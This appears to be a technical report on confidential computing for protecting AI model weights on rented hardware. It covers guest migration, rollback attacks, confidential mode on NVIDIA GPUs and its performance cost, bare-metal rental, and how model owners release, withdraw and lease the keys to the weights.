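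When a guest moved between machines under the older SEV and SEV-ES, the security controller on the first machine checked the one on the second against the guest owner's policy. In SEV-SNP, a migration agent does this job, and the agent is itself a confidential guest on the same machine as the guest it serves. An agent can serve many guests, but each guest can have only one agent. The guest's attestation report shows this link, so a model owner can see which agent could move the guest before sending the guest the key to the weights. The agent on the first machine authenticates the agent on the second, sets up a protected connection and sends what the new machine needs to rebuild the guest. The agent can also store a paused guest's state and restore it later, so the two machines need not be running at the same time.

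Intel's version uses a similar helper, called a migration TD. Swidowski and colleagues describe a live migration in detail, which in simplified form goes as follows:

1. The host on each side starts a migration TD. The source host must link its migration TD to the guest before the chip completes the guest's launch measurement.
2. The two migration TDs check each other's platform against a migration policy, which covers the guest's security settings and the minimum software versions.
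3. They exchange encryption keys for the transfer.
4. The source host sends encrypted packages of the guest's memory to the destination. The guest keeps running, so the host has to resend any memory that changes.
5. The guest stops for a short blackout while the hosts transfer its registers and other remaining state.
6. The guest starts on the new machine. Memory that has not yet arrived can follow afterwards, with the most urgently needed pages first.

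A guest is suspended throughout a cold migration. Cold and live migration are both transparent to the guest, which doesn't have to do anything special. Only one copy may run at any time, so the operator can't use migration to duplicate a guest.

The operator can therefore still choose when to try to move a guest, and it transfers the encrypted data, but it can only move the guest to machines that the helper's policy allows. The guest must also be set as migratable, which the customer can check through attestation. If the policy rules out every available machine, the operator can still hard-stop the guest.

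### The security cost of migration

Migration makes a confidential guest easier to run, but it also adds code that the guest has to trust. Version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module, which introduced live migration and guests nested inside other guests, has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. Swidowski and colleagues found five vulnerabilities in it. The most serious let a hostile host turn a migratable guest into one it could debug, which gave it full access to the guest's memory. Intel fixed all five in updates released between September and December 2025, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

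Guests that did not allow migration were safe from the most serious flaw. Swidowski and colleagues advised customers whose machines did not yet have the fix to check through attestation that migration was off. They also warned that, even with the fix, a careless policy could let a guest move to a host with known weaknesses. A model owner with valuable weights might reasonably keep migration off and accept more interruptions.

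AMD's design has a different weakness. Paradžik and colleagues built a mathematical model of the commands that software can send to the security controller, including those for swapping and migration. They used an automated prover to test nearly a hundred properties against an attacker who controls the whole network. Most of the important properties held, including those that prevent secrets from leaking and old messages from being reused.

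They also found that messages between a guest and the security controller are not tied to a particular machine. This helps a guest keep working after a move, but in the model an attacker could exploit it to undermine part of what an attestation report is supposed to prove. They also describe how a cloud company could mislead a third party into believing that a guest was running on a machine with secure, up-to-date firmware, because AMD does not specify how a migration agent must behave. Paradžik and colleagues could not try the attacks on real hardware because the standard open-source virtualization software for Linux did not yet fully support live migration of SEV-SNP guests. The attacks are therefore less certain in practice than the TDX flaw, which Google demonstrated on a working machine.

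### What cloud companies support

Cloud companies offer less live migration than the chip designs allow. In April 2026, Google Cloud made live migration generally available for guests with AMD SEV on its C3D machines, if the guest's operating system supports it. It also offers live migration for SEV guests on its N2D machines, and says in an announcement that memory pages there stay encrypted during the transfer.

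Both offers are for the original SEV, which AMD designed for a hypervisor that might have security holes but was not malicious. A model owner who distrusts the operator needs SEV-SNP or an equivalent, and those guests are harder to move. An older version of Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance* tells customers to create SEV-SNP guests with a maintenance policy of "TERMINATE", which means Google stops the guest when it has to service the host.

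When a shared host needs maintenance, AWS gives customers with SEV-SNP guests 14 days' notice, and they have to stop or restart the guest themselves to move it to a new host. Organisations that run confidential guests on their own servers can face similar limits. The documentation for KubeVirt, open-source software for managing virtual machines on a cluster of servers, lists live migration as unsupported for SEV guests.

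| Service | Type of guest | Moving the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, C3D and N2D machines | AMD SEV | Google can move it while it runs |
| Google Cloud, older instructions | AMD SEV-SNP | Google stops it for host maintenance |
| AWS, shared hosts | AMD SEV-SNP | The customer stops or restarts it after 14 days' notice |
| KubeVirt, on an organisation's own servers | AMD SEV | No live migration |

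Intel's live migration is at an earlier stage. The migration TD was not ready for review when Google examined the rest of the system in 2025. Microsoft and Intel have also jointly reviewed the module's migration code.

The lack of live migration is a smaller problem for a typical AI service than for a large database. The service can run the same model in several guests. Before maintenance, it can start a replacement guest on another machine, wait for it to receive the key to the weights, send new prompts there and shut down the old guest. This requires spare hardware and a key holder willing to approve the replacement. A long training run is harder to move because it has to save its progress and resume from there.

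### Rollback

A host that cannot alter a guest's stored data may still be able to supply the guest with an old version of it, which is called a rollback attack. Suppose a licence allows a hospital to get 100,000 answers from a model, and the guest keeps count on its encrypted disk. The hospital, which runs the server, copies the disk on the first day. When the allowance runs out, it restores the copy and restarts the guest. The old data is genuine and correctly encrypted, so the guest detects no problem and resumes counting from nearly zero.

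Confidential computing prevents the host from rolling back the guest's private memory, but does not by itself prevent rollback of the disk. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that the host controls data travelling between the guest and its devices, so it can try to supply old data as well as read or alter it. Disk encryption protects the data's secrecy and authentication tags can reveal changes, but neither shows whether the data is the latest version, because an old copy still has a valid tag.

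To detect a rollback, the guest needs a record of the latest version stored where the host cannot roll it back. Dinis designed a service called TEEMS for this purpose, which works alongside ordinary cloud storage that the customer does not trust. For each stored item, TEEMS keeps the encryption key, an authentication code, the latest version number and the access rules. A guest that reads an old copy can detect that its version number is out of date and reject the copy.

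The service keeps its records on several machines, using established methods to keep them in agreement. An operator that rolls back one machine cannot easily change the records on the others. But it can still disconnect the guest from the service. The guest must then either stop or continue with data that may be out of date. If it stops, its data is safe from rollback, but the operator has again denied service.

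The operator might also roll back the chip's firmware to a version with a known security hole. To guard against this, AMD's chips sign attestation reports with a key derived from both a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers. The derivation works in one direction only, so old firmware cannot compute the key that belongs to a newer version. A remote party that checks the report can see which version is running and refuse to send secrets to an outdated one. Intel also includes version numbers in its attestation reports, and after a serious fix it updates the attestation process so that customers can tell which machines have installed the fix.

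A model owner can avoid much of the problem by storing nothing important on the operator's disks. A guest that only answers prompts doesn't need to change the weights, and the owner can keep usage counts on its own servers. An old disk would then give the operator little more than an earlier version of the model, and the guest could not decrypt that version if the owner had stopped releasing its key.

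## Does the same hold on rented AI accelerators?

A confidential guest protects weights while they are in the memory of a server's main processor, the CPU. Large models run mostly on accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The guest must send the weights to the accelerator to run the model, and on an ordinary server the operator can read them in the accelerator's memory.

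The same largely holds on NVIDIA's accelerators, which are GPUs (graphics processing units), when their confidential mode is on. As with any confidential guest, the operator can't read the weights but can cut the model off at any time. NVIDIA has built this mode into three generations of GPUs: Hopper (including the H100), Blackwell (including the B200 and B300), and Rubin, which cloud companies began installing in 2026. The main differences are speed, how many chips the protection can span, and a new way of renting servers that takes the hypervisor away from the operator.

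### How the weights reach the GPU

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a GPU assigned to one confidential guest at a time. The guest runs on an AMD or Intel CPU with the protections already described. The CPU and GPU communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. Hardware engineers routinely test PCIe with analysers that record all its traffic, so NVIDIA treats the connection as exposed to the operator.

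Before any weights move, NVIDIA's driver in the guest and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, list the keys for an H100, which add up to 44. The weights then travel as follows:

1. The host reads the encrypted weights from disk and passes them to the guest through shared memory.
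2. The guest decrypts them in its private memory, with the key that the model owner released after checking the attestation.
3. The driver encrypts the weights again with a key that only the guest and the GPU hold. It puts the result in a staging buffer in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the GPU's compute protected region. This region takes up most of the GPU's memory.
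5. The GPU's processing units work on the unencrypted weights there.

The host can't access the protected region. The GPU also stops any processing unit that has used the region from accessing memory outside it, so a faulty or malicious program can't write the weights to memory the host can read. If the operator records an encrypted message and resends it, the GPU rejects it, because both ends count their messages and the old one no longer matches the count.

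The second encryption in step 3 is slow because software on the CPU does it. Newer hardware can avoid it by encrypting the PCIe connection and letting the GPU read the guest's private memory directly. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this design. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell, but adoption has lagged. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still supported only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026.

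Many models are too large for one GPU, so the GPUs also have to exchange data with each other. They do this over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switch chips. Hopper has an eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, in which one guest gets all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that join them. This mode encrypts data on PCIe but not on NVLink, a choice Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. Blackwell encrypts data on NVLink as well.

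The gap on Hopper probably matters more to the data owner than to the model owner. During normal use, each GPU keeps its share of the weights in its own memory, and the GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results, which depend on the user's prompt. The operator's software can't easily intercept this traffic because the switches belong to the guest, but someone who tapped the links could.

### Who switches confidential mode on

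The operator can set the GPU's mode. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect only after the next reset, as Gu and colleagues describe. A host administrator can change it with an NVIDIA tool or through the server's management controller.

An operator that switches off the GPU's confidential computing mode has to reset the GPU, which erases the weights. The guest then has to attest the GPU again before it can get them back, and the attestation report shows which mode the GPU is in. The operator could also try to load altered firmware, but the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

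Checking a GPU works much like checking a CPU. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret key in its hardware, and it derives another key for signing reports from this key and its firmware. A verifier in the guest checks the certificates against NVIDIA's, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any have been revoked, and compares up to 64 measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The model owner therefore relies on both the CPU maker and the GPU maker. The checks also need a network connection, so an operator that blocks access to NVIDIA's services can stop a new guest from passing them.

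Besides on and off, a third setting for developers keeps the encryption but lets them read the GPU's performance counters. Like the debug switch on AMD's CPUs, it deliberately weakens the protection, and a remote party has to check for it. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in developer mode reports that it is in that mode and fails attestation. In the full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until the guest's software or its user marks the GPU as ready, which should happen only after attestation succeeds.

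### What the operator can still read

Operators normally manage their thousands of servers remotely through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard with its own network connection. It works even when the main system has crashed. Through it, a technician can see the server's screen, turn the power on and off, update firmware and read details about each GPU, including its performance counters.

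According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode closes every path through which the controller could reach the tenant's data. The controller can still get basic information about the card's health, which the operator needs to notice problems such as overheating, and it can still control the server's power.

Confidential mode also turns off JTAG and the GPU's performance counters. JTAG is a set of electrical connections that engineers use to test and debug chips from the outside, and anyone who could use it on a running GPU might be able to read the chip's internal state. The performance counters, like those on a CPU, could reveal what a program is doing.

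Closing off these tools also makes the tenant's work harder. In confidential mode, programmers can't use the counters to find out why a program is slow, and even the usual method of timing an operation on the GPU becomes unreliable.

To test how well an H100 blocks reads by a hostile operator, Gu and colleagues tried to read every control register on the GPU from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 0.02% did, and almost all the others returned zero. That left 1,042 readable fields. NVIDIA hasn't published what they contain, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why they need to stay readable.

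The same study found leaks in the staging buffers. When the driver sends commands to the GPU's controller, it encrypts the contents of each command but leaves most of the accompanying details unencrypted, including the pointers that mark the next command. A hostile host could follow the progress of these commands and change the pointers, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Large transfers between the driver and this controller took measurably longer than small ones, so timing can reveal roughly how much data is moving. The researchers did not obtain any weights through these leaks. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the accompanying details as well.

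An operator can also measure how much electricity a server uses. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one B200 in confidential mode drew an average of 545 watts when handling 16 requests at a time and 712 watts when handling 64. An operator could therefore use power readings to estimate how busy a model is, but not to learn what anyone is asking it.

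### Resets and power cuts

The operator can still stop a model. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's protection does not cover attacks on availability in which a malicious hypervisor prevents access to the guest, for example by cutting the tenant's network connection or disconnecting the GPU's power. They acknowledge that no software can block such attacks. NVIDIA makes the same exception for its confidential containers, each of which packages an application in its own small confidential guest.

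NVIDIA does promise that a shutdown won't expose anything. The keys that protect the guest's traffic with the GPU exist only for that session, in hardware slots that the hypervisor can't read. The GPU destroys them when the guest ends or the GPU resets. During a reset, the GPU's security processor also wipes the memory before the host can see it again. A power cut has the same result for the operator, because the GPU has to start afresh when the power returns. The GPU's factory key survives, so the chip can prove its identity to the next guest.

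The hypervisor can pause a guest that uses a GPU, as it can any other. The CPU sends the GPU work in small pieces, so the GPU soon goes idle once its guest is paused, and the weights stay in GPU memory until the guest resumes. Moving a running guest is harder because it shares session keys with one particular GPU. Another GPU couldn't use a copy of the encrypted traffic, so the service needs a replacement guest instead.

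Some confidential guests need restarts even when nobody wants to stop them. In August 2025, NVIDIA said that Hopper's eight-GPU mode couldn't replace its encryption keys while a guest was running. To get new keys, users had to end the guest and launch it again, and a guest that used up its message counts would crash.

This design also protects the operator. A confidential GPU can't interfere with the host, and NVIDIA works with cloud companies to stop malicious tenants from damaging a GPU or leaving it unusable for the next customer.

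### How much speed confidential mode costs

If confidential mode made models much slower, few companies would use it. The most complete measurements for Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai. They used one server with two Intel Xeon CPUs and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each test twice on the same disks, once with an Intel TDX guest and confidential mode and once with neither.

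NVIDIA published its own measurements of a server with B300 GPUs, also with Intel TDX. It tested Qwen3.5-397B, a 397-billion-parameter model, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Both sets of results measure throughput, the number of tokens the system produces per second.

| Test | Model | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% less throughput |
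| One B200, improved software, up to 32 requests | Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% less throughput |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% less throughput |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% less throughput |
| Eight B200s, training | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | Each step takes 11–13% longer |
| B300 server, prompts of 1,024 tokens | Qwen3.5-397B | 2.0–7.5% less throughput |
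| B300 server, prompts of 8,192 tokens | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–3.6% less throughput |

The first two rows show how much performance depends on software. In the slow test, with 64 requests at a time, the average wait for the first token of an answer rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each further token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. This happened because confidential mode leaves the GPU idle while the CPU copies each finished token. Normally, the GPU calculates the next token during the copy. Moving the copy to a separate worker on the CPU fixes the problem, but common software for serving models didn't yet do this by default when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests.

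The CPU also incurs a fixed delay each time it gives the GPU a piece of work, because the instruction has to go through an encrypted channel. This raises the time per instruction from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In one common setup, the CPU sends about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, so the extra time adds up to more than 2 milliseconds per step. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of instructions once and having the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown per step from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

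With several GPUs, encryption on NVLink causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long to arrive. The effect on a model depends on how much its GPUs communicate. They exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt and relatively little while generating each token of the answer, so the overall slowdown is smaller for long answers. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the MiniMax model lost 14.4% of its throughput when it generated 256 tokens, but only 1.1% when it generated 2,048. Training involves heavy communication at every step, so its slowdown doesn't shrink in this way.

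Calculations on the GPU itself run at almost full speed, and Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use. Confidential mode reserves 0.7 of the roughly 183 gigabytes of memory that a program can use on each B200.

Both sets of figures come from companies with an interest in showing that confidential computing barely reduces performance. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its worst result was a loss of 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid also published their bad results, though, and explained what caused them. A performance loss of a few per cent is believable for a well-configured service that writes answers of ordinary length. A company that turns on confidential mode without changing its software could lose a third of its capacity.

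### Reloading 500 gigabytes after a restart

The weights stay in the GPU's memory once loaded, so the slow encrypted path from the CPU matters mostly when a model starts. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 gigabytes per second from the CPU to the GPU with confidential mode off. With it on, they report about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, and they don't explain the difference. At these rates, reloading 500 gigabytes of weights after a guest restarts would take about 10 seconds with confidential mode off, and about 50 or 140 seconds with it on.

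Dividing 500 by each rate gives the time over a single connection. But a single B200 can't hold 500 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over at least three GPUs. Each GPU has its own encrypted channel, and the GPUs can load at the same time. The last column assumes eight GPUs that each load 62.5 gigabytes.

| Mode and measured rate | Over one connection | Over eight at once |
|---|---|---|
| Off, 51.6 GB/s | 9.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
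| On, 10 GB/s | 50 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| On, 3.5 GB/s | 143 seconds | 18 seconds |

Using more CPU cores for a single GPU doesn't speed up transfers, because the encryption for each GPU runs on one core at a time. With 16 threads, the transfer rate fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

The disk or network that supplies the weights may be slower than any of these connections. If it delivers 5 gigabytes per second, the 500 gigabytes take 100 seconds to arrive whether confidential mode is on or off, and eight GPUs can easily keep pace. A real restart also includes starting the guest and attesting it, which Asad and Grunseid didn't time. The transfer takes a couple of minutes at worst, and an operator restarting a model is much more likely to be delayed waiting for the key to the weights.

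The slow path rules out some ways of saving memory. Some services keep part of a model in the CPU's memory and send it to the GPU when needed, or switch frequently between several models on the same GPU. Each transfer would take five to fifteen times as long over the slow path.

### How many GPUs the protection can span

In August 2025, a confidential guest on Blackwell could use only one GPU. NVIDIA has since raised the limit to eight, the number in a standard server. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March 2026 that it was running encrypted NVLink in production on B200 servers.

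Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. That is enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with some room left for the conversations it is handling. The largest frontier models may not fit, and a big training run does not, because it needs thousands of GPUs.

Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell makes it harder to spread a model over several servers. It blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the NVIDIA technique that lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory directly, because the network card isn't part of the protected system. The data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and on to the other GPU. At both ends it passes through the same encrypted staging buffers that slow down the loading of weights. Those run at around 10 gigabytes per second, whereas GPUs combining their results over encrypted NVLink reached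 156. Companies that process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another depend on fast transfers between the two. Asad and Grunseid expected confidential mode to make that arrangement harder, but didn't measure by how much.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs in a rack designed to be protected as a whole. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among these chips and was the first platform to extend confidential computing across a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain. This gives a model nine times as many GPUs, but the model owner relies on NVIDIA for both the GPUs and the CPUs.

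Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud by November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), though customers may not yet have been able to use them confidentially. In October, *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews, reported that Google would be among the first cloud companies to offer confidential computing across a rack, and named a Blackwell-generation machine as an example. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, said the same month that it intended to offer the feature on Rubin, beginning with selected customers' environments. Its first Rubin machines are a smaller version with eight GPUs. Protection for a full rack is therefore arriving, but it is much newer and less tested than protection for a single server,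 and data from a training run across many racks still has to cross an ordinary network.

### Renting a server without the operator's hypervisor

Google and CoreWeave both plan to start with bare-metal rental, in which a customer rents an entire physical server and the operator runs no hypervisor beneath the customer's software. AI developers often want whole servers anyway, because a large model uses all the GPUs and a hypervisor would add complexity without being needed to divide the server.

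Lambda, another company that rents out GPUs, says its bare-metal customers get direct access to the CPU, memory, GPUs and disks. They can also use the server's TPM, a security chip that records which software the machine started with, to check the system themselves. But the customer's operating system can't get into the network card, which contains a small computer that Lambda uses to control the server's connections.

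Ordinary bare-metal rental does not make a server confidential. The operator has no hypervisor that could read the customer's memory, but it still owns the hardware and runs the management controller, so it could restart the server with its own software or connect equipment to it. NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 to address this, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The product lets frontier model developers run their models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses, with the same kind of hardware isolation and attestation as a confidential guest. NVIDIA says that the model owner operates and verifies the environment itself and doesn't have to trust the server provider.

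The operator loses more here than with a confidential guest, because most of its finer controls were functions of the hypervisor.

| Power | Confidential guest with GPUs | Confidential bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| Read or change the model's memory | No | No |
| Pause the model and resume it later | Yes | No, because there is no hypervisor |
| Limit its share of the processor | Yes | No |
| Restart the machine | Yes, but the weights need a new key | Yes, but the weights need a new key |
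| Cut the network connection | Yes | Yes |
| Turn off the power | Yes | Yes, through the management controller |

The operator can still stop a bare-metal tenant completely by turning off the power, but if it suspects a break-in, it can't pause the machine to preserve the evidence, as it could with a guest virtual machine. Cutting the network connection is better than turning off the power in that case, because it stops the intruder from sending anything out and leaves the machine running. But an intruder's program that is already on the server can keep working and delete its own traces.

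### Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and earlier designs

Google and Amazon rent out their own AI accelerators, TPUs and Trainium, alongside NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's protections don't cover these chips. A confidential guest on the CPU isn't enough either, because the weights have to leave it for the accelerator. To match a confidential GPU, an accelerator needs memory that the host can't read, an encrypted connection to the guest, and a key for proving what it is and which firmware it runs.

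Even with all of these, the model owner would have to trust different parties than with a rented GPU. When Google rents out an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA vouches for the chip and Google operates it, so the two would have to work together to deceive the customer. When Google rents out a TPU in its own data centre, Google both vouches for the chip and operates it, as Amazon does with Trainium, so the customer has to rely on the same company they want protection from. Attestation would still help against a dishonest technician or an intruder, who can't normally obtain the manufacturer's signing keys, but it would help much less against the company as a whole or a government that could compel it. The roles separate again if another organisation buys TPUs and runs them itself, and Observer reports that sales of TPU systems have contributed to Google Cloud's growth.

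Earlier research shows why the chip's designer has to be involved. *Graviton*, a design from 2018, proposed changing the part of a GPU that receives commands to protect each customer's work from the host. Gu and colleagues explain that outsiders can't modify NVIDIA's chips, so Graviton's designers could only test the idea by emulation. *HIX*, published a year later, changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU instead, but left that connection and the GPU's memory open to physical attacks. Other researchers tried using software alone. *Honeycomb*, for example, analyses a GPU program before it runs to check that it behaves safely. Researchers have been able to adapt the hardware of some less common accelerators, so confidential computing isn't inherently limited to GPUs.

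If a developer runs one model on several kinds of chip, its weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre where the model runs, as elsiejang1 points out. Using confidential mode on every NVIDIA GPU would be of limited use to a model owner whose weights were also unprotected on somebody else's accelerators.

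## Who decides whether a model runs when its owner holds the keys?

When a confidential model runs on somebody else's server, the operator supplies the machine and the model owner supplies the key to the weights, so either can prevent the model from starting. Once it is running, the operator can still stop it at any moment, but the owner can stop it only if the guest's software must repeatedly get the owner's permission to continue.

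### Key release step by step

The model owner does most of its work before the server starts. It builds and signs the guest's software, encrypts the weights and writes a policy for releasing the key, as NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes. It then puts the key and the policy into a key service, a program that stores keys and releases them only under set rules. After that, the operator can safely store the encrypted weights on its disks.

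Owners commonly use two keys, a method called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the data key. The owner can store the encrypted data key next to the weights because it is useless without the key service. To withdraw a model, the owner can simply disable the second key, which locks every stored copy of the weights that depends on it without the owner having to find or change any of them.

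When the operator launches the guest, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The guest starts without any secrets. It opens an encrypted connection to the key service through the operator's network.
2. The key service sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The guest generates a fresh pair of keys and collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPUs. The reports cover the measured software, the challenge and the guest's new public key.
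4. A verifier checks the reports' signatures, certificates and measurements. It may send the GPU reports to NVIDIA for checking.
5. The key service checks the result against the owner's policy. It also checks that the owner has not disabled the key.
6. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the data key with the guest's public key and sends it. The operator's equipment carries the message but cannot open it.
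7. The guest decrypts the weights in its private memory and passes them to the GPUs over their encrypted connection.

The challenge stops the operator from reusing a genuine report from months ago, before somebody found a vulnerability in the chip's firmware. Encrypting the data key for one guest prevents anyone else from using the reply. The reports have to cover the CPU as well as the GPUs because the guest on the CPU sets up the connection and controls what passes through it. Intel therefore recommends checking both together. If the key service checked only the GPUs, the operator could run the guest without protection and read the weights as they passed through it.

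A legitimate update can also make the exchange fail. A new driver or firmware version changes the measurements, so NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for new reference values before the key service releases real keys to the updated machine. If the operator installs an urgent security fix without warning the key holder, the model may no longer start. The key holder therefore has some influence over when the operator updates its own servers.

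### Where the key service runs

Anyone who can change the policy can release the key, so it matters who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

The most convenient place to keep the keys is the cloud company's own key service, in the model owner's account on the same cloud that runs the model. Some of these services can already check attestations from the cloud's own TEEs. However, the key service is then run by the company that the encryption is supposed to keep out. An outside intruder could get past the encryption too. Suppose someone takes over a model owner's administrator account on AWS. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to grant themselves access and asks the service to decrypt. The confidential guest's hardware protections don't stop this attack because it never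 involves the guest.

As a second option, the model owner can run the key service on its own machine, possibly with a different cloud company. The operator's staff then have no policy to edit. A dishonest employee of the owner or an intruder in its network could still edit the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic overstate the benefit when they write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker doing so. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers that confidential computing does not cover. The owner also has to protect the keys, secure a connection across the internet and check attestation reports correctly, which takes some difficult engineering. A mistake in checking the reports could send the key to an unprotected machine.

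The key service can also run inside the TEE alongside the model. It generates the key there, and the key never leaves, so nobody, including the model owner's staff, can extract it by editing a policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels, meant for models with dangerous capabilities, as effectively requiring this arrangement. The remaining way to override it is to get a new version of the key service approved that gives the key away.

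Running the key service inside the TEE can let the operator destroy the key by turning off the power. Some TEEs have no lasting storage for secrets, so the service may have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory. If the key is lost, every copy of the weights encrypted with it becomes useless. The owner then needs a second TEE that holds the same key, or an original copy of the weights to encrypt again.

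The safest place to keep the key secret differs from the best place to withdraw it. An owner that runs the key service on its own machine can disable a key without anyone's cooperation. If the service runs in the operator's building, the owner's order to disable the key has to cross the operator's network, and the operator can unplug the cable before the order arrives. The service would then keep releasing the key under the last policy it received.

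NVIDIA describes a layout with this weakness, in which the model owner loads its keys into a key service on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves the choice of an external key manager to the operator at sites that use Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many servers). A model owner who wants to be able to withdraw a model from such a site should insist on a key service elsewhere, or on one that stops releasing keys after some time without contact from the owner.

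Wherever the key service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a guest needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an attacker fewer chances. The operator bears much of the burden, because if its server crashes overnight, the model may stay down until someone at the model owner connects the key service. An automatic connection would avoid the delay, but then no person would review the request.

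### Rebooting a server after the owner has disabled the key

Suppose that a hospital runs a licensed model on its own server with eight B200 GPUs. The hospital's disks hold the 500 gigabytes of encrypted weights, and the key service runs on a machine that belongs to the model owner. On Monday, after a dispute over payment, the owner disables the key. The model keeps answering because the guest decrypted the weights weeks ago. On Thursday, the hospital reboots the server to fix a hardware fault:

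1. The hypervisor shuts down the guest, which erases the decrypted weights and the guest's keys.
2. The server comes back up, and the hospital launches the same guest with the same GPUs.
3. The guest asks for a challenge and returns its reports. They pass every check, because the hardware and software have not changed.
4. The key service finds that the owner has disabled the key, and refuses to release it.
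5. The guest cannot decrypt the weights, so the model does not start.

The operator can stop the model but cannot restart it once the model owner has disabled the key. NVIDIA expects its customers to test for this. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, decryption should fail at start-up, and the service should not run on permission it was given earlier. The test should leave a record of the refusal with the key's ID and the policy version, along with the guest's start-up error, so that the hospital can find out why the model did not start.

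The hospital still has the server, the software and the encrypted weights, but it can't decrypt the weights without the key. It could replay the message that delivered the key last time, but the private key needed to open that message was lost with the old guest. Removing the attestation code from the guest wouldn't work either, because the decision is made on the owner's machine and the altered guest would have the wrong measurement. Setting back the server's clock has no effect on the key service. The key service would also refuse another server, and an older copy of the disk holds the same encrypted weights.

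Pausing the guest would have been safer for the hospital than rebooting. A paused guest keeps the decrypted weights in memory and can resume without a key, so an operator that expects a dispute has a reason to put off repairs that need a reboot. A guest that keeps the data key and stays running while its GPUs reset might also be able to load the weights again without asking for permission. The model owner can reduce this risk by having the guest delete the key as soon as it has loaded the weights.

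### Stopping a copy that already has its key

Now suppose the owner wants the hospital's copy to stop at once, perhaps because someone there is selling access to it. The owner disables the key, but the hospital disconnects the server from the internet, leaves the power on and keeps using the model over its local network.

Disabling the key does not affect this copy, because the guest needed the key only to decrypt the weights at start-up, and the decrypted weights are already in the GPUs' memory. The owner could send a shutdown command if the guest's software accepts one, but the hospital can block it.

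The weights stay secret throughout, so the hospital can use the model but cannot copy it. The hospital has to keep this one guest running, because a crash, a power failure or a GPU reset ends the service for good. It also cannot start a second guest to share the load. On Hopper GPUs in the eight-GPU mode, the guest would eventually crash anyway when it used up its encryption message counts. However, a careful operator with backup power might keep a newer server running for months.

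The owner has this problem only if the operator refuses to cooperate. When the operator is a cloud company and one of its customers is misusing the model, the owner can ask the company to stop the guest virtual machine, which the hypervisor can do within moments.

### Key leases

A key lease is permission to run the model for a limited time. The guest's software stops the model when the lease expires, unless the key service renews it. The operator can block a renewal but cannot forge one, so disconnecting the server now causes the model to stop at expiry instead of letting it run longer.

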